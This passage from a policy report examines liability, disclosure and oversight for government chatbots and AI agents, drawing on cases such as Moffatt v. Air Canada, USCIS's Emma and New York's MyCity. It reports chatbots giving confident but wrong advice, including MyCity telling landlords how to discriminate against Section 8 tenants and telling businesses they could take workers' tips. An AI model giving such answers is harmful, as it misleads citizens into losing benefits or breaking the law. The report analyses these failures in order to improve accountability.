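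*'It is a bad look'*, an article in the *eJournal of Tax Research*, takes its title from a senior tax official's remark about the refusal to waive the interest. It notes that the letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name printed in the signature block. The printed name had an effect similar to that of a chatbot's persona, since it suggested that a particular person had considered the case.

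Under the majority's reasoning, a chatbot's answer is even less likely to count as a decision, because no official is involved in writing it. The same reasoning could also hurt citizens when software refuses a claim that nobody has thought about, because a court might find that there is no decision to review. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) uses the case to ask how far traditional doctrines still suit automated government. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

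### Why Air Canada had to pay

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The law firm Lerners explains that the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, but that Moffatt did not open it. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed the C$880 fare difference.

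The airline's defence is relevant to personas because Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity", in the tribunal's words as reported in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability*. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on.

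This was a small-claims ruling by a tribunal in British Columbia, so other courts need not follow it. Moffatt recovered money even though the chatbot contradicted a page one click away, while Richmond, whose official form was out of date, recovered nothing. An American citizen could not easily bring a claim like Moffatt's against the federal government, because the main statute that allows people to sue it for wrongful acts excludes misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. A federal agency therefore has little need to argue that its chatbot is a separate entity.

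### Simple answers to complicated law

The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the term "automated legal guidance" for chatbots and similar tools that agencies use to explain the law. For *Automated Agencies* (2023), they surveyed such tools across the US federal government and interviewed the officials responsible. They found that the tools sometimes presented unsettled law as clear, added the agency's own interpretation or omitted exceptions, often without notice to the user. Officials told them that the information was correct, but also that people did not or could not rely on it. No agency published an archive of changes to its tool's answers, so someone who followed an old answer might be unable to show what it had been.

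Emma, the immigration service's chatbot, had answered more than 35 million inquiries from 11 million users by 2020. The service reported a "success rate" of 93% in English and 90% in Spanish. It linked these rates to a fall in "I don't know" responses, so they may measure how often Emma gave an answer rather than how often the answer was right.

Blank and Osofsky imagined a permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative, and asked Emma whether permanent residents could leave the country for that long. Emma replied that travel of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". That is accurate, but someone applying for citizenship must normally have lived in the United States continuously for five years, and an absence of six months to a year breaks this period unless the applicant can persuade the immigration service otherwise.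 The resident could therefore keep her status but unknowingly delay her citizenship.

Even a careful user might miss the problem. Emma's reply included a link on physical presence, which explained that an applicant must have spent at least 30 of the past 60 months in the country. A user who had been away for eight months could still have up to 52, well above the minimum. The text mentioned a "separate continuous residence requirement" only after the physical presence rules, and the user would have had to look further to learn that the trip could break it.

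The Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant is a decision tree that asks preset questions, with each reply determining the next, until it reaches an answer. Blank and Osofsky found that some answers matched tax law, while others simplified it for or against the taxpayer. A taxpayer who relies on a favourable simplification may underpay and later get a bill with a penalty, while one who relies on an unfavourable simplification may overpay and never find out. The blog Procedurally Taxing summarises their argument that people may rely more on such answers than on a leaflet because the answers seem tailored to them.

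UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* points out that the people most likely to use these tools cannot afford a lawyer or tax preparer. A taxpayer with an accountant may read the same wrong answer, but the accountant can catch the mistake.

Blank and Osofsky first wrote up their research for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. In response, ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) made twenty recommendations, including that agencies let users obtain a dated and timed written record of the conversation, tell them that the tool is not human, and offer to connect them with a person when it cannot answer. ACUS also recommended that an agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's answers say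 so prominently, including in the written record. Because a language model writes a new answer each time, an archive of prepared answers is of limited use, and the user's own record has become more important.

ACUS asked agencies only to "consider whether" a person who relied on an answer in good faith should have a defence against penalties. Blank and Osofsky went further in 2023, proposing that this defence always be available to people who rely reasonably on an answer. They would also let people hold an agency to general statements that don't depend on information they entered. The second proposal excludes tailored answers like the tax assistant's, which can be wrong because the user entered the wrong facts.

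### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City introduced the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help small business owners. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told business owners they could keep part of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*. Both practices are illegal in the city.

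Here the wrong advice could hurt people who had never used the chatbot. If a court held the city to the chatbot's answer, the landlord would escape punishment and the tenant would lose the flat. The defence against penalties that Blank and Osofsky propose would be fairer, because a landlord who had acted in good faith would pay no fine but would still have to consider the tenant.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses* that the city left the chatbot online after its errors became public. The city did strengthen the disclaimer to say that the answers were not legal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quoted Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, on the Air Canada case. "That can't happen to government", he told a panel, because the city could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".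 Kim was speaking about trust, but his remark comes close to describing the law on claims for federal money, because the federal government faces much less risk than an airline does from a claim like the one against Air Canada.

Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and said improvements would make it the best of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York’s functionally unusable business*. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and soon announced that he would end it. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly US$600,000, and the city had not set a date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). VICE later described it as gone. Mamdani had cited it as an example of waste while explaining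 a US$12 billion budget gap, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). His concern about wasted money, more than the chatbot's wrong advice, led to its closure.

### Does a warning help?

A disclaimer may prompt people to check an answer, and it may help the agency in court if they don't. America.gov advises visitors to double-check important information, but it also promises that "you get official answers back instantly", as Oberoi reported. A woman who types in her dates and circumstances, as the site invites her to, and gets a confident reply has several reasons to believe it despite the general warning.

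The rest of a reply can also weaken its disclaimer. America.gov told Scribner that it could not give investment advice, then listed ways that families typically invest for a child, such as Trump Accounts. A parent could easily take this list as investment advice.

Experiments on personas have not directly tested whether a confident manner cancels out such a warning. The closest evidence, the Pennsylvania experiment with false health advice, suggests that it might. A chatbot without a persona could have the same problem if people trust it because it carries the government's brand, as some early users of GOV.UK Chat did. A link beside the particular rule, with a prompt to check it, would probably work better than a general notice.

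Checking also takes work. A user who heeds America.gov's warning has to consult the agency websites herself, which America.gov was meant to make unnecessary. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal did not expect a customer to check one part of a website against another, as Business Law Today notes. A prominent warning might have changed the outcome, because it makes reliance look less reasonable. A government's disclaimer could therefore weaken a citizen's case in court even if it never persuaded anyone to check.

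"AI can make mistakes" also doesn't tell citizens who bears the consequences of those mistakes, which is what they most need to know. A notice that followed ACUS's advice could read, "We may decide your case differently from this answer, and you may have to repay money you receive because of it." Fewer people might then use the chatbot, but those who did would understand the risk.

### Would liability end free advice?

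Agencies can reply that they would stop answering questions if every wrong answer cost them money. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in Richmond's case, writing that estoppel "might create not more reliable advice, but less advice". It added that people of limited means would suffer most, because they cannot pay for private advice. Blank and Osofsky worry about the same people, who are the least able to spot a wrong answer. The two sides disagree partly about whether poor people lose more from free advice that is sometimes wrong or from having less of it. If a chatbot is right 92% of the time, as in the earlier example, closing it would probably hurt more people than it protected.

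The court also reasoned that the government could not expect perfection from hundreds of thousands of employees. This applies less well to a chatbot, since an agency can test one system before release and correct it for everyone at once. But an agency still has good reason not to guarantee everything its chatbot writes, because one system can also repeat the same mistake to everyone. If 10,000 people received the advice that Richmond did and each lost US$3,993, compensating them would cost almost US$40 million. People might also get a favourable answer from a language model by leaving out facts or insisting on the answer they wanted, and then produce the transcript as evidence.

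An agency that pays nothing for its chatbot's errors has less reason to fix them. New York kept its MyCity chatbot running for nearly two years after journalists reported that it gave wrong advice. Political pride may explain the delay better than the law does, but the delay would have been harder to defend if the city had had to pay for each wrong answer.

A legislature can also choose remedies that cost less than making every answer binding. Congress sometimes passes a private law to compensate a particular person for bad official advice, but few people who have lost US$3,993 could expect one. Protection from penalties costs the government only the fines it would have collected. Backdating a late claim, as Congress did for Social Security, costs more, but it pays people only what the legislature already meant them to have. With backdating, the pensioner would need a dated transcript to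 show why he had not applied, and the department would then owe him the year of supplement it would have paid if the chatbot had been right.

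## What oversight do public AI agents need?

Backdating a claim repairs a mistake only after someone has noticed it, and the man with the pension supplement needed a neighbour to tell him. Oversight should catch such mistakes earlier, or at least make them traceable. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada all have rules that could help, but most apply only when software helps to decide somebody's case, so almost none of them cover an assistant that only answers questions.

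### The duty to say it is a machine

The main exception is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the provider of an AI system that talks to people to make sure they know it is AI, unless that is obvious. A public authority counts as the provider if it puts a chatbot into service under its own name, whether it built the software or had a contractor build it. The duty therefore covers a council's chatbot that only answers questions about kindergartens.

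The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they give national authorities a shared interpretation. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the conversation starts, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", is usually enough. The word "assistant" isn't enough on its own, nor is a sentence in the terms and conditions.

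A human-like persona also makes it harder to justify omitting a notice. The Commission counts a human profile picture or a human-sounding voice as evidence that the system is not obviously a machine. It also rules out the exception to giving notice where the public includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities who may not recognise AI, and almost every government service has such users. In riskier settings, such as legal assistance and complaint handling, one notice is probably not enough and the system should repeat it.

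The Commission adds that agents that carry out tasks must disclose on whose behalf they are acting, because people need to know who is accountable for the consequences. A government agent that books an appointment or files a form would therefore have to name the authority it is acting for, not just give a first name like "Emma".

The duty has limits. It doesn't cover simple software that sends fixed replies by rule, because the Act doesn't treat that as AI. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined under the Act. A notice also does little for people who know they are using a machine and trust it anyway, as some early users of GOV.UK Chat did.

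### Rules that begin with a decision

The AI Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, cut, stop or reclaim them. Under Article 14, these systems must be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Articles 26 and 27 require the public body to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, tell claimants that the system is helping to decide their case, and assess the effects on their fundamental rights before first use. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

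Benefits agencies will not have to follow most of this for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards were late, and the EU found that compliance would take more effort than expected. Public authorities' systems already in use when the duties start have until 2 August 2030. An agency that introduces a benefits system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Claimants probably can't use the right to an explanation before December 2027 either, because that right, though outside the postponed chapter, depends on a system being high-risk.

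Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that recommends to a caseworker whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, even though the caseworker decides. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application is also high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt from the duties for high-risk systems if the caseworker has to review what it finds. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

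The European Commission's draft examples for benefits don't include an assistant that tells a claimant, based on her own facts, whether she qualifies. Such an assistant seems to assess eligibility. But in its credit examples, the Commission treats a tool that tells applicants how their answers may affect approval as mere support, which would not be high-risk. The final version should settle whether the benefits assistant is high-risk, because an agency could otherwise describe it as mere support and avoid every duty except the notice.

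An older limit comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to face decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions if a law authorises them with safeguards, if they are necessary for a contract, or if the person explicitly consents. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

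The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the United Kingdom's version of the rule. British organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. The woman who missed her housing benefit deadline has a hospital discharge letter, so a British agency would need her explicit consent or specific legal authority before letting software alone decide whether to accept her excuse. Neither the EU nor the British rule covers a chatbot's general answer, because it is not a decision about anyone.

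### The American and Canadian rules

US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is used in decisions about benefits or about people's "ability to apply" for them. Before releasing a high-impact system, agencies must test it, write an impact assessment, have someone who did not build the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk. They must also monitor the results and offer people a timely human review and an appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies must stop using any system that doesn't comply.

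America.gov probably falls outside these rules while it only explains things, because no agency bases a decision on its replies. This may change if the site starts taking applications in early 2027, as its operators have promised. Even when the rules do cover a system, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, though the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. Small, short pilots are also exempt.

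Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. FedScoop found that some did, others reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether. An agency may have an honest reason to reclassify, since a first list of high-impact systems can easily be too long. But reclassification also lets an agency comply by changing a label, and an outsider would have to read each published summary to tell which had happened.

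Canada's rules cover more kinds of software. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support a federal administrative decision, and requires them to allow human intervention when appropriate. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes systems that produce a summary or score for an official to read before deciding. The directive covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to officials, but not one that directs a client to government websites. It also covers pilots if their output affects real clients. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, which deals with nearly every adult in the country.

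Canadian government departments have to complete a questionnaire before they use an automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it, and the score determines the system's impact level. According to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at level 2 or above also need a peer review.

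Which systems the rules cover matters as much as the duties they impose, since Robodebt needed no AI. OMB excludes software that follows only human-written rules, and the EU's definition would probably exclude it too. Canada's directive leaves out simple calculations but covers rule-based software that replaces an official's judgment, which fairly describes Robodebt.

### Does a human in the loop catch the errors?

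All these rules rely on people to check the software at some point. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all three approaches wrongly assume people can do this checking, because the research he reviewed shows that they mostly can't. They accept bad advice from the software, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart.

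*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, then made a decision about the teacher's employment. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, people were also more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

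The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the effect may fade as the scandal is forgotten. But the result could also mean that civil servants are less prone to selective adherence than the public. Overall, the experiments are weak evidence that officials blindly obey computers and somewhat better evidence that reviewers can add their own bias.

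They also gave people a single case and time to think about it. An official who has to approve 200 proposals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each:

7 × 60 ÷ 200 = 2.1 minutes

A reviewer with little time can check that the dates on the screen match, but can't ring a hospital. The compliance officers whom Robodebt replaced had time to make enquiries. Even a conscientious reviewer will tend to repeat the software's mistake if they have only the information the software used.

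An agency can test how well its reviewers catch the software's errors. It could slip 50 invented cases with wrong proposals into the queue and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers correct 12, they catch 24% of the planted errors. If the software also gets 80 of every 1,000 real proposals wrong, and reviewers catch those errors at the same rate, about 61 of the 80 get through. The agency should also plant some correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

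### How a nominal reviewer protects a bad system

The promise of a human reviewer can increase trust in AI, whatever the reviewer does. In an online experiment in Japan published in 2021, Naomi Aoki described to respondents the use of AI to prepare care plans for older people. They trusted this use more if they read that humans would remain in the decision loop, although they could not know how carefully those humans would work. The American experiments by Longoni and colleagues also found that such a promise reassured people.

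A nominal reviewer can also change the system's legal position. If the software alone stops a housing benefit, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If an official approves each proposal, the agency can argue that a person made the decision and Article 22 no longer applies. The SCHUFA ruling makes this argument harder, and guidance from European data protection authorities has long required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. But a claimant still has to find out how little time the official spent on her case. If an error becomes public, the official is also the easiest person to blame.

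Human oversight thus gives the agency public trust, a better legal argument and someone to absorb the blame, even if it corrects no wrong decisions. Green warns that oversight can legitimise a faulty algorithm in this way. He would instead put the burden on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would have a say before the system starts.

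Green's proposal is demanding, and agencies would still need people who can correct individual cases, including someone to read the discharge letter. But by his argument, agencies can't count an official's presence as a safeguard without a measurement like the one above.

### Eight requirements

The failures described so far suggest what an agency should have to do, and no current law requires all of it.

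An AI agent's persona should not imply more authority than the system has. An agency should have to show that the software can do a job before giving it the title, which Albania did not do with Diella. The system prompt should also forbid phrases such as "I have decided" where the software can't decide. OMB's listed sources of risk include the use of AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible. Giving software a caseworker's name and manner encourages this expectation.

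Citizens also need to see at a glance whether they have received advice or a decision. The pensioner treated a reply as final. A sentence directly under the answer could have read, "This is not a decision. You can still apply." Decisions should arrive separately, as dated documents with reasons and a reference number, never as messages in a friendly chat.

Every message with consequences should name the office responsible for it. On a site like America.gov, a citizen needs to know which organisation operates the site and which agency would decide her claim. The message should also give the office's address and the telephone number of the staff in charge. Robodebt's first letters left out that number.

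Citizens should be able to get a dated record of the conversation, as ACUS recommended, and the agency should record which model, instructions and official pages produced the answer. An anonymous service can do this without storing names. It could add a digital signature to the transcript, a code that only the agency can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the text. The citizen would keep the transcript, and the agency could later confirm that it is genuine.

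When the agent hands a case to a person, that person must be able to change the outcome. The transcript should go with the case so that the claimant doesn't have to repeat her story. The agency should also count how many transferred cases reached someone with the power to decide them. It would learn much less from a count of closed cases, as in Atlanta.

People need a way to appeal outside the chat, because they may stop checking an online account, as many did in Michigan. An agent may help someone write an appeal, but an appeal made by letter, phone or visit should count just as much. If a person types "this is wrong and I want someone to look at it", the agent should explain how to appeal and pass the message to an official. The software should not judge whether an angry message is an appeal, because if it gets this wrong, the person can miss her deadline.

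The agency's contract with the vendor has to give it access to logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and the right to show its records to a court or an auditor. OMB tells agencies that can't see a product's code to test it by asking it questions and observing the answers, and advises them to make sure vendors don't train their systems on the test questions. The vendor has less to lose than the agency when something goes wrong. *Government must use AI to reduce friction* (Horton, 2026) quotes Matthew Hills of ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, telling a London conference that if trust erodes, "it erodes with the buying entity".

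Finally, a named official must have the power to suspend the system, and the agency should set the conditions for suspension in advance. For example, a chatbot might have to stop answering questions on a subject once tests find that more than 5% of its answers are wrong. Such a rule would make it harder to keep a faulty chatbot online for as long as New York kept MyCity. If the system makes decisions, suspending it must also stop the letters and debt collections already under way.

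### Testing the persona before release

Before release, an agency can compare a plain version of its agent with a human-like one. Both should use the same model and official pages, and give the same notice that they are AI. The plain version has a label such as "Housing benefit information" and a neutral tone, while the human-like version has a name, a face and a warm manner. The agency randomly assigns each person to one version, so that any difference in the results comes from the persona or from chance.

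The agency should first test the agent with volunteers and invented cases, so that nobody loses money. Each volunteer gets a short file about a fictional claimant and uses the agent to work out what she should do. Most of the agent's answers are right, but the testers have planted a few errors. One answer promises a payment the rules don't allow, another treats an eligible claimant as ineligible, and a third omits the "good reason" exception. The testers correct every error before the volunteers leave.

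Testers record how many people complete the task correctly and how many act on a planted error. They also need to record how many reject a correct answer, because a version that makes people suspicious of everything would otherwise look safe. Afterwards they ask participants who would decide the claim and where they could complain. Participants who name the agent, "Emma", have made an important mistake about who is responsible.

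In the test of appeals, half the files end with a correct refusal and half with a wrong one. A good version leads people to appeal against the wrong refusals without encouraging pointless appeals against the correct ones. The total number of appeals would not show which kind of refusal people appealed against.

How many volunteers the test needs depends on the size of the effect worth detecting. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who act on a planted error with each version, a standard formula gives the number for each version:

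n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If 60% of people act on the error with the plain version and 70% with the human-like one, n is about 353, or roughly 700 volunteers in all. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, the agency would need almost 1,500 volunteers for each version. Small councils can't run tests this large, though a national agency can, so councils that use the same vendor should share a test.

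The evidence on warmth is a reason to test the agent's tone separately from its name and face. By testing four versions, with and without each of these two features, the agency could keep a harmless name and drop a tone that makes people careless. It should also use automated tests to ask each version several thousand questions and see whether the tone changes the answers.

The agency should try both versions with real claimants only after that, this time without planted errors, and count successful claims and appeals. This stage needs far more people because the effects are probably small. If 40% of users of the plain version succeed with a claim and the persona raises that to 42%, the formula gives a sample of nearly 9,500 people for each version. In the EU, both groups must still be told that they are dealing with AI, because the European Commission does not extend the testing exemption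 to tests in real-world conditions.

The agency should decide before the trial what result would make it drop the persona. For instance, it could keep the persona only if the human-like version helps more people complete a claim and causes no more than two extra people in every hundred to act on a planted error. If it waits until after the trial to decide, it may be tempted to focus on higher satisfaction scores and ignore the other results. It should also analyse the results separately for people with weak reading skills and people using a second language, if it has recruited enough of them to draw conclusions.

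### A housing benefit agent at four levels

Suppose the housing department starts with an agent that only gives general information. In the EU, the AI Act requires the AI notice and little else for such an agent, and the American and Canadian rules for decisions would probably not apply. The main danger is that the agent omits the "good reason" rule, so the department should test for this before release. The woman who was in hospital can then read the rule, follow the link and keep a transcript. Giving the agent a first name does little harm here if the tests show that people still check its answers.

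At the next level, the agent asks about her circumstances and replies that a hospital stay probably counts as a good reason. The law is least clear here, as the EU draft shows, and Canada's examples include neither a chatbot that advises clients on eligibility nor one that estimates their chances. Whatever its legal category, the agent should now state that the department has not decided anything, name the office that will decide, and offer to transfer her to an official there. The planted-error test becomes more important because she can't easily check the answer herself.

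With permission to carry out transactions, the agent can lodge her objection. It should first show her the exact text, the receiving office and any attachments, then wait for her approval. The European Commission expects agents to identify themselves again at such steps. She should then get a receipt with a reference number. If she has mentioned in passing that her boyfriend often stays the night, the agent must not add this to her file on its own initiative. It should ask the question the form would ask and tell her what the answer may affect. In the United States, an agent at this level may already count as high-impact if it controls whether someone can apply.

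If the department delegates decisions, it could let the software restore a benefit on proof of a hospital stay but send every proposed refusal to an official. Most people would get a quick answer, and staff could focus on the cases where a mistake does the most harm. The software would still be regulated. The European Commission would treat even a system that only grants benefits as high-risk, because a wrong grant can lead to a later demand for repayment. The decision letter should leave out the agent's persona and give the department's name, the reasons, and the ways to appeal. The department should also plant errors in the cases officials review, to test whether they catch them.

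### When safeguards keep people out

Oversight can keep people from getting what they are entitled to. Every extra notice, approval and transfer takes time, and someone who is ill or has little data left on her phone may give up. People also stop reading warnings they see too often. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises providers to fit their notices to the setting. At the conference Horton reported on, British officials wanted AI to reduce friction for citizens but were cautious where inaccurate systems could seriously affect someone's life. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict whenever a check delays a payment.

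The delay can be long. If the housing department has 2,000 renewals a week and sends them all to ten officials, who each work 35 hours a week and need 15 minutes per case, they can finish 1,400 and the backlog grows by 600 a week. After ten weeks, 6,000 people are waiting, and a new case takes more than four weeks to reach the front of the queue, during which a claimant could lose her flat.

If the software approves the straightforward renewals and officials review only the 500 in which it proposes to cut or stop a payment, the reviews take 125 hours a week, which four officials can manage. The other six can answer the telephone. Some approvals may be wrong, and the department may later ask for the money back, so it should also check a random sample of approvals.

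OMB asks agencies to design appeals that don't place unnecessary burdens on the individual. One way is to keep paying the benefit until an official has reviewed the proposed cut. At £120 a week, a four-week delay would cost the department £240,000 for each weekly batch of 500 cases, much of it paid to people who turn out not to qualify. That is a serious expense, but it gives the department a reason to hire enough reviewers. If payments stop at once, claimants bear the cost of the delay, and the department has less reason to shorten it.
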